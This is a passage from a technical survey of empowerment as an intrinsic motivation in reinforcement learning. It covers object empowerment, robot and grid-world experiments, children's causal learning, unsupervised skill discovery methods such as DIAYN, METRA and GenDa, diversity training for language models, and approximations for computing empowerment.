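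However, 7.79 bits is a total, and an agent can't tell from it that the box is responsible. To measure control over a single object, Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi proposed object empowerment in *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*. It is the channel capacity from the agent's actions to that object's state. In their experiments, an agent on a 10-by-10 grid has to get a can into a waste bin. It can push the can with its body or fetch a picker, a tool that holds on to the can. With a six-step horizon, the agent's control over the can averaged 0.6 bits without the picker and 1.4 bits with it.

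Rasheed and his co-authors then compared the picker with a broom, which pushes the can but doesn't hold it. With a three-step horizon, the averages were 0.52 bits for the picker, 0.28 for the broom and 0.23 for the agent alone. Ordinary empowerment, computed over the full state of the world, didn't reliably show this difference. With a one-step horizon, it was the same for both tools, because it counted each new position of the tool whether or not the can moved too. With longer horizons, it could be higher for the broom, since an agent with a broom can leave the can behind and so reach more combinations of positions.

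They also added object empowerment to a task reward that took away one point for every step until the can was in the bin. The agent needed 37,438 episodes to learn the task with the task reward alone, 31,003 with ordinary empowerment added and 28,841 with object empowerment added. These are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations of 2,400 to 3,800 episodes, so the advantage of object empowerment over ordinary empowerment is uncertain. In a second task, the agent started with a tool in hand, and object empowerment reduced the number of episodes needed from 15,555 to 11,672 with the picker and from 52,872 to 37,658 with the broom.

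Rasheed, Polani and colleagues, in *Object Empowerment-Driven Tool Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to worlds with several tools and objects. Object empowerment measures how much control an agent has over an object. In one world, an axe gave the agent some control over a tree and a pickaxe gave it some control over a wall. A key and a tin opener scored zero for both the tree and the wall, so by this measure they were not tools in that world, although a key would presumably score above zero in a world with a lock. The agent could then pick the tool with the highest score for the object in its task. Object empowerment does not determine which object matters, so a person still had to choose it by setting the task.

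### A robot dog and a book

Some things that an agent can't control still affect what it can control. Klyubin and colleagues showed in 2008 how an agent might detect them, using a Sony AIBO robot dog. The robot lay on a desk and moved only its head. Every two seconds it tilted its head to a random angle, and just before the next movement it measured the distance to whatever was in front of it with a noisy infrared sensor. The experiment lasted 1,000 movements. Every 200 movements, the experimenters put a book in front of the robot and left it there for 100.

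The book changed how the angle of the head affected the sensor reading. An agent that doesn't know whether the book is there has to average over the two situations, which lowers its empowerment, as it did for the agent that didn't know whether the lamp was on. Klyubin and colleagues tested whether the robot's own data could make up for this. They used an automaton, a very simple program whose memory holds one of two values. After each movement, it reads the angle and the distance and either keeps its value or switches. An evolutionary search, with no information about the book, looked for the automaton whose value, when treated as known, raised the robot's empowerment the most.

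They calculated empowerment for many ways of sorting the angles and distances into bins, which is why each result is a range:

- without any knowledge of the situation, 0.52 to 2.03 bits;
- with knowledge of whether the book was there, 0.61 to 2.15 bits;
- with knowledge of the best automaton's value, 0.56 to 2.15 bits.

When knowing about the book made a significant difference, the search tended to find an automaton that achieved nearly the same gain, and the automaton's value matched the book's presence or absence well. The robot could not move the book, so its object empowerment over the book was zero. The book still showed up in the search because it changed the effects of the robot's movements.

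The differences are small, about a tenth of a bit at either end of the ranges. The experiment also made the problem easy. The book was the only outside factor that affected the robot's empowerment, and two values were enough because there were only two situations. The two-second pause kept the effects of successive movements from overlapping. Even so, 1,000 movements were too few to rule out chance correlations, and Klyubin and colleagues had to penalise automata whose value was correlated with the robot's choice of angle.

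### Senses that fit what an agent can do

The robot's sensor stayed the same, but an agent can also gain control by acquiring better senses. Klyubin and colleagues let an agent's sensor evolve in a grid world with a source at its centre that emitted a signal that weakened with distance. The agent could stay still or move to one of the four neighbouring cells, and it had up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around its body. Its sensor indicated only which detector received the strongest signal.

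The evolutionary program started with five random sensors, added or removed detectors at random, and kept the five best designs in each generation. A design's score was the agent's four-step empowerment minus a small penalty for each detector. Klyubin and colleagues ran the program at least ten times, for 1,000 generations each, and repeated this for starting points at different distances from the source.

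When the agent started up to 11 cells from the source, the best sensors had their detectors in a blob that roughly covered the source. The agent can use such a sensor to locate itself relative to the source in both dimensions. From 12 cells onwards, the best detectors formed an arc, which indicates only the direction of the source. Arcs also appeared in the population at shorter distances, but they gave the agent less empowerment there than blobs did. Klyubin and colleagues specified neither shape, but they limited the detectors to ten cells from the agent in each direction, so it was harder to place detectors around the source when the agent started farther away. The distance at which blobs gave way to arcs probably depends on that limit.

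The experiment supports the idea that empowerment can match an agent's senses to its abilities, but a sense that matches an ability isn't necessarily useful. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an animal that lives in complete darkness and can produce a flash that its eyes can see. Empowerment would favour keeping both the flash and the eyes, even if they never helped the animal find food or avoid danger.

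### Children, adults and star machines

In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues propose that empowerment and causal learning support each other. If a causal relation is one in which changing X changes Y, then an agent that looks for actions with varied and predictable outcomes is looking for causal relations. Knowing more of these relations lets it bring about more outcomes. The idea might also explain how children learn about causes when there are far too many possible causal models to compare. A child could begin with its own actions and whatever reliably follows them, and build a larger model from there.

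Some of the evidence comes from babies. In the 1970s, the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to babies' feet so that kicking moved the mobile, and babies as young as three months learned to kick to move it. In experiments of this kind, babies kept going even when they only glanced at the mobile to check that it was moving. John Watson found that babies smiled and cooed when an effect consistently followed their actions, but not when the same effect occurred independently of them.

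Learning an accurate causal model does not always increase an agent's empowerment, although Gopnik and her colleagues write that it "necessarily" will. They count the moon's influence on the tides as causal, but nobody can move the moon, so learning about that influence gives a person no control over the tides. An agent that looked only for control could miss causal relations of this kind.

Their own experiments used machines that turned one star into another. In the first study, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched a narrator put stars into the slots of three machines. The first machine produced the same size of star from every slot, the second produced a small, medium or large star depending on the slot, and the third produced the three sizes at random. Choosing the slot gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of control over the star's size in the second machine and 0 bits in the other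 two.

The experimenters then added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked the participants to make an extra-small star. Among the children, 46% used the new slot on the second machine, as did 81% of the adults, compared with 33% expected by chance. Both groups also preferred this machine for making hats of different sizes and light bulbs of different brightness. These results show that people can recognise a controllable machine, but not that they value control for its own sake, since anyone who has to make a small hat will choose the machine that reliably makes small things.

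A better test is which machine people keep when they don't need to produce a particular outcome. When asked which they would keep to make new things for work, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the second machine. When asked which they would keep to play with, 59% of the adults still chose it, but the children split about evenly among the three. Both groups were more interested in the random machine for play than for work. An agent that maximised empowerment would have chosen the second machine each time and had no preference between the other two. For work, however, more people chose the machine that always made the same star than the random one.

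The second study posed the noisy-TV problem within a single object, a star with one feature that could be controlled and another that varied at random. On one machine, the slot determined the star's size and its brightness was random. On the other, the slot determined brightness and size was random. When 66 children and 60 adults were asked to choose a machine to make things bigger, 73% of the children and 80% of the adults chose the one that controlled size. To make things brighter, 71% of the children and 88% of the adults chose the one that controlled brightness. Children of this age can therefore ignore random variation in one feature while they use another, at least when they know which feature they want to change. It is less clear whether they look for control when they have no such aim, although studies of how people explore open-ended games suggest that empowerment plays some part.

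### Causal models in learning agents

Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a program that alternates between causal learning and the search for control.

1. The agent collects experience and trains a dense model, which predicts each part of the next state from every part of the current state and action.
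2. It learns a causal mask, a table of ones and zeros that records which of these parts influence which others. Applying the mask to the dense model gives a causal model that ignores irrelevant parts.
3. It explores by looking for situations in which its empowerment is higher according to the causal model than according to the dense one, and uses what it finds there to improve the mask. It repeats this step many times.
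4. It learns a task, using the causal model, the task reward and a bonus for curiosity.

Cao and colleagues tested their program on finding the causal links among objects whose colours affected one another. They ran two existing methods for detecting such links, each by itself and as part of the program. In the most densely connected network, the first method found 92% of the true links by itself and 97% as part of the program, while the second improved from 79% to 90%. In two simpler networks, the first method already found at least 99% of the links by itself, so it had almost no room to improve.

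In another test, with a setup close to a real noisy TV, a simulated robot had to press a button to turn a screen green while a video played in the background. The program learned to do this and collected more reward than an earlier causal method. Because the robot also received a task reward, the test doesn't show that it would have picked out the button by seeking control alone.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from empowerment. Cao and colleagues simplified the calculation by leaving out two of the three terms in their formula for the difference in empowerment. The remaining term measures how much the causal and dense models' predictions differ, so an agent can score well wherever the models disagree, even if it has little control there. Step 3 may therefore work mainly because it directs the agent to situations that help it correct the mask.

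### Believed and actual control

The agent in this program needed a model of its world before it could look for control. So does any agent that computes its empowerment, because the calculation starts from a table of probabilities that is already a causal model of what the actions do. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged that most of their calculations required a world model in which they could return the agent to the same situation and try something else. Empowerment therefore can't be an agent's first source of knowledge about what it controls, but it can help an agent with a rough model compare places, tools and senses, and find out what else would be useful to know.

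An agent can build its first model by random trial and error, because actions chosen at random have no common cause with the readings that follow. The robot dog got its data this way, but it had only one kind of action and one sensor. To do the same for five-step sequences on the open grid, an agent would have to try 3,125 sequences from a single cell, each of them many times if the world were noisy.

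Nobody can list all the possible actions and outcomes for a language model that acts as an agent, so Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated effective empowerment from the text of the agents' interactions. In language games and web browsing, agents with higher estimates tended to do better on tasks. The estimates help an evaluator compare agents, but they don't show that an agent knows what it can control.

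An agent's control also depends on what it knows about its current situation. *Active Inference* illustrates this with a simulated T-shaped maze that has cheese at the end of one randomly chosen arm and an electric shock at the end of the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it can't get out, and it keeps seeing whatever it found there.

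At the start, left and right each offer an even chance of cheese or shock. The agent predicts the same results for both, so it has two distinguishable options and 1 bit of empowerment. If it enters an arm, its empowerment drops to zero. If it visits the cue first, it learns what each arm contains, so all three actions have different predicted results and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Neither the maze nor the available actions have changed, and an observer who could see the cheese would have calculated 1.58 bits from the start.

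The agent in this maze was uncertain, but the experimenters had given it the correct probabilities, so the control it believed it had (its subjective empowerment) equalled its objective empowerment. With a wrong model, the two can differ in either direction. A pedestrian who presses a disconnected button at a crossing may believe they have 1 bit of control over the traffic lights when they have none. A prisoner who doesn't realise that the cell door is unlocked has more control than they think. Salge and colleagues therefore treat the empowerment an agent computes for itself as an approximation, which a poor model can distort.

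Chance alone can produce such errors, even though pure noise contributes nothing to true empowerment. Suppose a lamp goes on and off at random, and an agent presses a useless switch on two occasions and leaves it alone on two others. There is a one in eight chance that the lamp will be in one state both times the agent presses and in the other state both times it doesn't. If that happens and the agent relies on these four trials alone, it will estimate that it has 1 bit of control over the lamp. An agent that seeks empowerment is especially prone to this error because it will be drawn to places where its model overestimates its control.

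An agent that overestimates its control tends to correct the error, because it goes back to the lamp, keeps testing the switch and soon finds that it does nothing. Underestimates can last much longer, because an agent that believes a door is locked has no reason to try the handle. Jung and colleagues' pendulum agent avoided this problem because its scores also favoured actions with uncertain results, which maximising empowerment alone doesn't do.

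## The case that maximising empowerment teaches skills

A child can know that kicking a ball moves it and still be unable to kick it into a goal. The third proposed use of empowerment is to teach an agent such abilities. The agent practises a set of skills until an observer could infer each skill's label z from the states the skill leads to. It can do this without a task or a model of its world. Gregor and colleagues point out that an agent may control its surroundings well even if it can't predict them.

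Suppose an agent has three skills. One always ends at a door, and the other two always end at a window. The agent has only two options, whatever routes it takes to the window. If it goes to the door half the time, the mutual information between skill and destination is 1 bit. It can reach log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits only if the agent changes one of the duplicate skills to end somewhere new. Training that raises the mutual information therefore replaces duplicate skills with new ones, which increases the number of outcomes the agent can bring about on demand.

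In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) give several reasons for learning such a repertoire before there is a task. If a task gives a reward only at the goal, an agent without skills learns nothing until it reaches the goal by luck. Practice often takes almost no resources, whereas a person has to spend time judging whether the agent has done well. A long task also requires fewer decisions when the agent chooses among skills that each last many steps instead of choosing every action. Eysenbach and colleagues want skills to differ in the states they lead to rather than in the actions themselves, because an observer can't see some differences in action, such as how hard a robot arm grips a cup that doesn't move.

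### A classifier that supplies the reward

The mutual information between the label Z and the state S depends on how well the state gives the label away:

I(Z;S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = average of [log₂ p(z|s) − log₂ p(z)].

The designer chooses p(z), the probability of each label. The difficulty is p(z|s), the probability that an agent found in state s is following skill z. To calculate it exactly, one would have to know how often every skill visits every state. Skill-learning methods instead train a neural network, the skill classifier q(z|s), to guess the label from the state. Using the guess can't inflate the result, because

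average of [log₂ p(z|s) − log₂ q(z|s)] = average of D(p‖q) ≥ 0.

Here D(p‖q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only if they agree. It follows that

I(Z;S) ≥ average of [log₂ q(z|s) − log₂ p(z)].

This is the variational lower bound on mutual information. A better classifier brings the bound closer to the true value, and skills that are easier to tell apart raise both the bound and the true value. The expression in brackets depends on only one state and one label, so the agent can receive it as a reward at each step. Training repeats the following loop.

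1. Draw a label z at random, for instance one of four equally likely ones.
2. Let the agent act for an episode using the policy for that label.
3. Show the classifier the states that the agent visited, and give the agent the reward log₂ q(z|s) − log₂ p(z) for each.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the rewarded behaviour more likely.
5. Tell the classifier the true label, and train it to guess better next time.

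With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.25. If the classifier gives the right skill a probability of 0.7, the reward is log₂(0.7/0.25) = 1.49 bits. The maximum reward is 2 bits, when the classifier is certain and correct. If the classifier can't tell the skills apart, it gives each a probability of 0.25 and the reward is zero. If it gives the right skill only 0.05, the reward is −2.32 bits.

The mutual information is the average of these rewards, so it is lower than the reward for a correct guess. Suppose that in every state the classifier gives 0.7 to one skill and 0.1 to each of the others, and that these probabilities are accurate. The agent then receives 1.49 bits when the most probable skill is correct, which happens 70% of the time, and −1.32 bits otherwise. The average is 0.7 × 1.49 − 0.3 × 1.32 = 0.64 bits.

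When all labels are equally likely, the term −log₂ p(z) adds the same amount to every reward, but removing it would change what the agent learns. The rest of the reward is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive. Without the added 2 bits, the agent would receive a negative reward at nearly every step and do best by ending the episode as soon as possible. Eysenbach and colleagues keep the term to encourage the agent to stay alive, and suggest removing it for tasks that the agent should finish quickly. A skill learner's tendency to survive may therefore come from a constant in its reward and have little to do with control.

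The number of labels also limits how much information the skills can convey, so four skills can convey at most 2 bits. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) points out that a good number is hard to choose in advance because it depends on properties of the environment that are not yet known.

### From Variational Intrinsic Control to predictable skills

Gregor and colleagues built an early version of this loop, Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), in which the classifier uses only the first and last states of an episode. They tested it in a grid world where the agent had a 20% chance of being pushed at random after each step. The agent learned 30 skills, which took it to different parts of the grid.

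VIC worked with a few skills and a simple linear model but failed with neural networks. Gregor and colleagues suspected that the reward was too unstable because it came from a classifier that was still learning. They also found that the method discouraged exploration. When a skill reaches a new state, the classifier has not been trained on that state and will probably be wrong, so the agent gets a low reward. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), a comparison of several such methods, argues that this is unsurprising, because empowerment counts only influence that the agent can recognise.

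In a second version, Gregor and colleagues dropped the labels and trained a network to infer each of the agent's actions, given how the episode ended. The agent earns a reward when the ending makes its actions easier to infer. Even a random episode helps to train the network, because every episode ends somewhere. In a four-room grid 25 cells wide, this time without random pushes, the agent achieved control equivalent to 403 distinguishable states. In a small grid with three blocks to push, it achieved about 1,200.

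Another of their tests resembled the noisy TV. The agent saw pictures of two handwritten digits and could raise or lower the value of either, but the handwriting changed at random. There were 3.6 billion possible pairs of pictures and only 100 pairs of values. The agent gained control of 99.5 states, so it had learned to tell the digits apart and ignore the handwriting without being told which digit was which.

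Eysenbach and colleagues returned to explicit labels in DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"). Their classifier predicts the label from every state instead of only the last, so the agent gets feedback throughout the episode. They also kept all labels equally likely. In VIC, the agent had learned to choose its more successful skills more often, much as the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm favours action sequences with distinctive outcomes. An action sequence's outcomes are fixed, but a skill gets better only with practice, so the skills that did well early received nearly all the practice and the agent soon used only a handful.

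DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable. This pushes the skills apart, because a skill that moves randomly would often stray into the states of a nearby skill.

Without any task reward, a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk in many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. In several standard tests, at least one skill solved the intended task.

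Eysenbach and colleagues then found that all three agents learned their standard task faster when they started from the most suitable skill than when they started from scratch. This comparison leaves out the time spent learning the skills, on the assumption that practice time doesn't count or is spread over many tasks. In a harder test, a second policy, the controller, chose which skill to use for the next 10 or 100 steps. The half-cheetah learned to jump hurdles this way, the ant learned to visit five waypoints in order, and both outperformed methods that had no skills. The ant did better still when the classifier received only the ant's centre of mass, which was a hint from the designers about which differences would matter.

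A controller can plan ahead only if it knows what each skill will do, and a recognisable skill can still be hard to predict. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, addressed this with a method called DADS. It uses the other way of writing the mutual information:

I(S′;Z|s) = H(S′|s) − H(S′|Z,s).

The next state S′ should vary a lot between skills but little within one. DADS therefore replaces the classifier with a network that predicts the next state from the current state and the skill label. The reward compares the likelihood of the observed step under the chosen skill with its average likelihood under other skills drawn at random. A step that is four times as likely under the chosen skill as on average under the others gives a reward of log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

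After training, the agent uses the same network to plan. Given a task, it predicts the outcomes of several sequences of skills, picks the sequence with the highest predicted task reward, carries out the first skill in that sequence and plans again. A simulated humanoid followed a changing series of goals this way with no further training. Sharma and colleagues report that planning over skills clearly outperformed standard methods that plan over single actions.

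### Why tiny movements are enough

A robot with four labels could learn to run in four directions. It could also stay in place and hold one leg in four slightly different positions. If the classifier can distinguish the positions without error, both sets of skills score the full 2 bits, and the second set is much easier to learn.

The randomness in DIAYN pushes skills apart, but only until the classifier stops confusing them. Suppose two skills end 10 centimetres apart, each with a random error that is typically 1 centimetre. A classifier that knows the layout confuses them less than once in a million attempts, so moving the endpoints 10 metres apart would add practically nothing to the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledged that slight differences are enough to distinguish skills.

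Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, saw this happen when they trained 100 skills for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors. They first gave a single classifier all the robot's motion readings: speed, rotation, tilt, and the angles and speeds of its joints. The reward rose faster than in any other version, but most of the skills stood still in different poses. On average, the skills covered 22.2% of the range of each measured quantity. Coverage rose to 42.9% when the classifier received only speed and rotation, and to 49.6% when it also received tilt.

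The best result, 58.7%, came from averaging the reward over three separate classifiers, one for speed and rotation, one for tilt and one for the joints. If a robot stands still in a hundred different poses, its skills can be distinguished by the joint classifier but not by the speed classifier. Coverage is measured over speed, rotation and tilt but not joint positions, so robots that move score higher, though the scores are consistent with the behaviour the researchers observed. The coverage figures come from simulation, but the researchers also ran the skills on a real A1. They had added penalties for collisions, jerky movements and the like, so mutual information was not the only objective.

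Splitting up the senses requires someone to decide which differences are worth having. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) looked for a more general solution. They traced the problem to the definition of mutual information, which compares probabilities but ignores how far apart two states are. They replaced it with a measure based on the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another.

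METRA learns a map that gives every state s a position φ(s), and each label z is a direction on the map with length 1. The agent's reward for a step from s to s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

which is the distance it moves in the direction of its label. The map has to keep any two states that are one step apart within a distance of 1. Two states can therefore be no farther apart on the map than the number of steps it takes to get from one to the other.

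The rewards for an episode add up to (φ(last state) − φ(first state)) · z, because the intermediate terms cancel. A robot that advances 0.8 units per step for 50 steps earns 40. A pose that it can reach in five steps is at most 5 units away, so the robot earns no more than 5 by reaching it and nothing further by holding it. Waving a leg back and forth earns nothing overall, since the leg keeps returning to the same positions.

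Counting steps also makes sense for camera images, where a flickering light may change more pixels than a walk across the room. Park, Rybkin and Levine report that METRA was the first method of its kind to learn varied ways of moving a simulated quadruped and humanoid directly from images. Its map usually has few dimensions, and training tends to use them for whatever takes longest to traverse. For a walking robot, this is usually its location rather than the exact position of each leg.

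*Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) keeps METRA's map and reward but goes back to a lower bound on mutual information. This matters because METRA does not strictly maximise mutual information, so its success might seem to count against empowerment as a way to learn skills. The paper's method, contrastive successor features (CSF), trains the map φ by using it to identify, from a list of labels, the one the agent was following when it stepped from s to s′. Each label z is scored by (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z. CSF doesn't need METRA's limit on the length of a step or the extra procedure that enforces it.

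Standing still no longer works because the score depends on φ(s′) − φ(s). If the agent doesn't move on the map, this difference is zero, every label gets the same score, and the classifier can only guess. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues tested whether this restriction on the score matters. When they replaced the score with a more flexible classifier, training became less stable and the behaviour got worse, because the classifier fitted its data too closely and the skills exploited its sensitivity. A skill-learning agent thus seems to need a classifier that cannot detect certain differences.

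A map based on distance doesn't prevent all duplication. Running north and running east require the same leg movements in a different orientation, yet an ordinary method learns them separately. In *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) built rotational symmetry into the map, so the agent can rotate a skill to a new direction by rotating its label. They proved that in a world with this symmetry, the restriction doesn't lower the best achievable score. In simulated locomotion, their agents covered more ground than agents trained with a strong distance-based method and learned later tasks more efficiently.

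### Reusing frozen skills

If skills are a repertoire, a controller should be able to use them in new tasks without retraining them. Park, Oh and colleagues tested this in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) and found two problems with METRA and CSF.

The first problem is that labels change their meaning during training. Label 7 may make a robot run left early on and run forwards later, but the agent keeps learning from stored episodes in which 7 meant left. The method, GenDa, relabels each old episode based on its direction on the current map. A further term keeps the new labels spread out, because the map could otherwise collapse into a small region.

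The second problem is that a skill can depend on where the agent learned it. The robots always started at the centre of the world and knew their coordinates. When Park, Oh and colleagues moved the starting point, METRA's skills produced different paths, even though the ground was equally flat everywhere. GenDa hides from the skill policy whatever the map already records, mainly location, and leaves it with information about the robot's own body.

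They then froze the skills and trained a controller whose only reward was one point for reaching a goal. The table gives the share of goals reached, averaged over four training runs.

| Simulated body and task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual start | 35% | 52% | 83% |
| Humanoid, random start | 8% | 4% | 68% |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 1% | 0% | 41% |
| Quadruped, usual start | 50% | 81% | 78% |
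| Quadruped, random start | 1% | 4% | 35% |
| Dog, usual start | 1% | 1% | 55% |
| Humanoid from images, usual start | 36% | 35% | 48% |
| Quadruped from images, random start | 18% | 30% | 40% |

METRA's quadruped reached 81% of the goals from its usual starting point but only 4% from random starting points. Its skills covered a lot of ground in training, but they were mainly routes from that usual starting point. A version of GenDa that was given its location also covered a lot of ground but did poorly from random starting points, so coverage alone is a weak test of a set of skills.

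GenDa also needs less training. After 2 million steps instead of 10 million, its humanoid reached 73% of the goals from the usual start and 77% from random ones, although success in the hard maze fell from 41% to 14%. Park, Oh and colleagues add that a reward for covering distance encourages large movements, which makes delicate work with the hands harder to learn.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) provides strong evidence that reusable skills can help with difficult tasks. Its program learned skills without using the game's score, then used them to set records on a group of ten hard games among agents that learn from a single stream of play. But the program found these skills by identifying features of the game that change slowly, so the result supports learning skills without reward but provides little evidence for or against using mutual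 information to do it.

### Skill labels for language models

Skills can be ways of answering a question as well as movements. In *UpSkill*, Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to give varied answers to the same question, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning for correct answers tends to make a model's attempts more alike. Variety is useful when a program can check the answers, because one correct attempt is then enough. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of five succeeds 92% of the time. If all five are copies of one answer, the chance is still 40%.

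UpSkill puts a label such as "Strategy 3" in front of the question. The model earns a reward for a correct answer and another for an answer that gives away its label. No separate classifier is necessary, because the model can calculate how likely its text would have been under every label. The second reward is the sum, over the pieces of text in the answer, of

log [p(piece | question, label, text so far) / average of the same probability over all labels].

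Shah and colleagues first trained a small model to make arithmetic expressions from single digits. With the correctness reward alone, it succeeded 79.3% of the time with one attempt and no more often with five. With five labels, its success rate rose to 89.7% over five attempts but fell to 39.0% for a single attempt. The model tended to use different arithmetic operations with different labels, and some of these operations seldom worked but solved problems that the others couldn't.

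They then used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 2,000 for training and 500 for testing. Training for correctness raised the five-attempt success of Qwen 2.5-7B by 3.8 percentage points, and adding the label reward increased the gain to 7.0. For Llama 3.1-8B, the gains were 2.8 and 3.6 points. Single-attempt success did not fall this time. The label reward alone, which uses no information about which answers are correct, raised Qwen's five-attempt success by 5.2 points and Llama's by 0.8.

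The method did not help everywhere. A 1.5-billion-parameter model already heavily trained in reasoning gained 5.2 points from the correctness reward but lost 9.8 with the label reward added. The GSM8K training gave no advantage on HumanEval, a programming test. Shah and colleagues also left out failed training runs, so their figures show what the method achieves when training goes well.

Answers, like a robot's poses, can differ in trivial ways. Two solutions may be easy to tell apart by their wording and still contain the same mistake. Shah and colleagues proved that success over several attempts improves as the mutual information between label and answer grows, but only by assuming that strategies which produce different text also have different chances of success. That assumption would not hold if only the wording changed. They also tried a reward based on the meaning of the answers, but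 it brought no significant improvement.

### Exercising control without seeking more

Critics can fairly object that none of these agents maximises empowerment in the original sense. The agents in the survival experiments moved to states from which they could do more, whereas a skill learner starts each episode in or near the same place and learns to do different things from there. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji et al.) states that skill learning is not empowerment.

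Suppose an agent with four labels starts in the corner of a walled room. It can earn the full 2 bits by walking to four nearby cells, so it has no reason to go to the middle of the room, where it would have more options. One of its skills could even be jumping into a pit it can't escape, which an agent that sought empowerment would avoid. If no other skill ends there, the classifier will identify the skill at every remaining step of the episode, and the agent will collect the maximum reward while it is stuck.

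The disagreement is partly about what "empowerment" means. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* uses it for the mutual information between skills and final states. Eysenbach and colleagues describe DIAYN as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are whole skills. Gregor and colleagues use the word both for an agent's control in a given state and for the long-term aim of reaching the state with the most options. Their method estimates that control, and they suggest that an agent could use the estimate to pursue the long-term aim.

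Skill learning raises effective empowerment from a given starting state. If it found the best possible set of skills, effective empowerment would equal potential empowerment in that state, so skill learning does carry out the maximisation in the definition of empowerment. However, it does not choose which state to be in. The cart-pole controller made that choice but learned no skills.

The experiments with skills therefore support the claim that raising effective empowerment can teach an agent a reusable set of skills, provided that something prevents it from learning skills that differ only trivially. They don't show that an agent would acquire such a set by seeking states of high potential empowerment. Ji and colleagues have since combined the two approaches by training a second policy to go to the states where the learned skills indicate the most control.

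## Can empowerment be computed in large worlds?

Skill learners have controlled simulated humanoids and a real four-legged robot, but the agents that looked for states with more options were confined to grids, small block worlds and machines with very few moving parts. Seeking potential empowerment means solving one optimisation problem inside another. To compare the states it might move to, the agent must first find the best mixture of actions for each one. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) find the idea appealing but call the full calculation intractable.

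Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, worked out that the computation required by the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm is proportional to Nᴷ × S² for N actions, a horizon of K steps and S states, because each of the Nᴷ action sequences can start and end in any state. On a 20-by-20 grid with five actions, a five-step horizon requires a table of 500 million probabilities, and a ten-step horizon requires 1.6 trillion. Adding a single movable box raises the number of states from 400 to almost 160,000. If the agent sees the grid as a 20-by-20-pixel black-and-white image, the number of possible images has 121 digits. A computer a thousand times as fast would add only about four steps to the horizon.

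Tiomkin and colleagues accept that nobody knows an efficient way to compute empowerment for arbitrary systems. Its supporters have therefore looked for approximations. An agent that chooses between neighbouring states doesn't need their exact values, as long as the approximation ranks them correctly.

### Pruning action sequences

One approach is to consider fewer sequences. The agents in the lava worlds tried 1,000 at random, but in 2011 Anthony and colleagues proposed a more selective method called impoverished empowerment. The program lists all sequences of a few steps and keeps only the ones that contribute most to empowerment. It then extends each of these by a few more steps and prunes again, building long sequences in stages.

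Suppose an agent with five actions works in stages of five steps and keeps 20 sequences after each stage. The first stage has 3,125 sequences and each later one has 20 × 3,125 = 62,500. A horizon of 25 steps takes about 250,000 sequences instead of 300 quadrillion. A little noise in the model improves the selection of which sequences to keep, because it makes outcomes in adjacent cells overlap and so favours sequences that end far apart. Without noise, two sequences that end in adjacent cells count as much as two that end in opposite corners.

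Pruning fails when a sequence is valuable only for what comes after it. A cell next to a closed door may look no better than the other cells nearby, and if the program discards the sequences that lead to it, the calculation leaves out everything behind the door. Even with pruning, the agent needs a model of the world and has to repeat the search in every state it scores.

### Inferring the actions from the outcome

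Mohamed and Rezende replaced the table of probabilities with neural networks. One network, the decoder, takes the states before and after a sequence of actions and predicts the sequence, much as a skill classifier predicts a label. It predicts one action at a time, so each extra step of the horizon adds a fixed amount of computation instead of multiplying the total. The accuracy of its predictions gives a variational lower bound on the mutual information, as it does for skills.

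Let u(a) be the average logarithm of the probability that the decoder gives to sequence a after seeing its outcome. In its simplest form, the estimate of empowerment is

E(s) = log Σ exp u(a),

where the sum runs over all action sequences. The agent in the corner of a walled grid shows why this works. Two of its five actions move it to a new cell, and from the new cell the decoder can tell which action it took, so each of these contributes 1 to the sum. The other three leave the agent in place. The decoder can't tell them apart, so each contributes 1/3. The total is 3, which gives log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, the same as the exact calculation.

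Adding up all the action sequences would again take exponential time. Mohamed and Rezende therefore trained further networks to learn a good mixture of sequences and to predict the logarithm of the sum directly from the state. After training, the program can score any state without listing sequences. It can also work from images instead of a table of states.

They compared the estimates with exact values in worlds of up to 400 states, which were small enough for exact calculation. Although the agent received only images of 20 by 20 pixels, the estimated maps of empowerment matched the exact ones. Both methods gave the highest scores to the centres of a large room and a cross-shaped room, and to the area near the doors between two rooms. In the two-room world, the correlation between estimated and exact values was 1.00.

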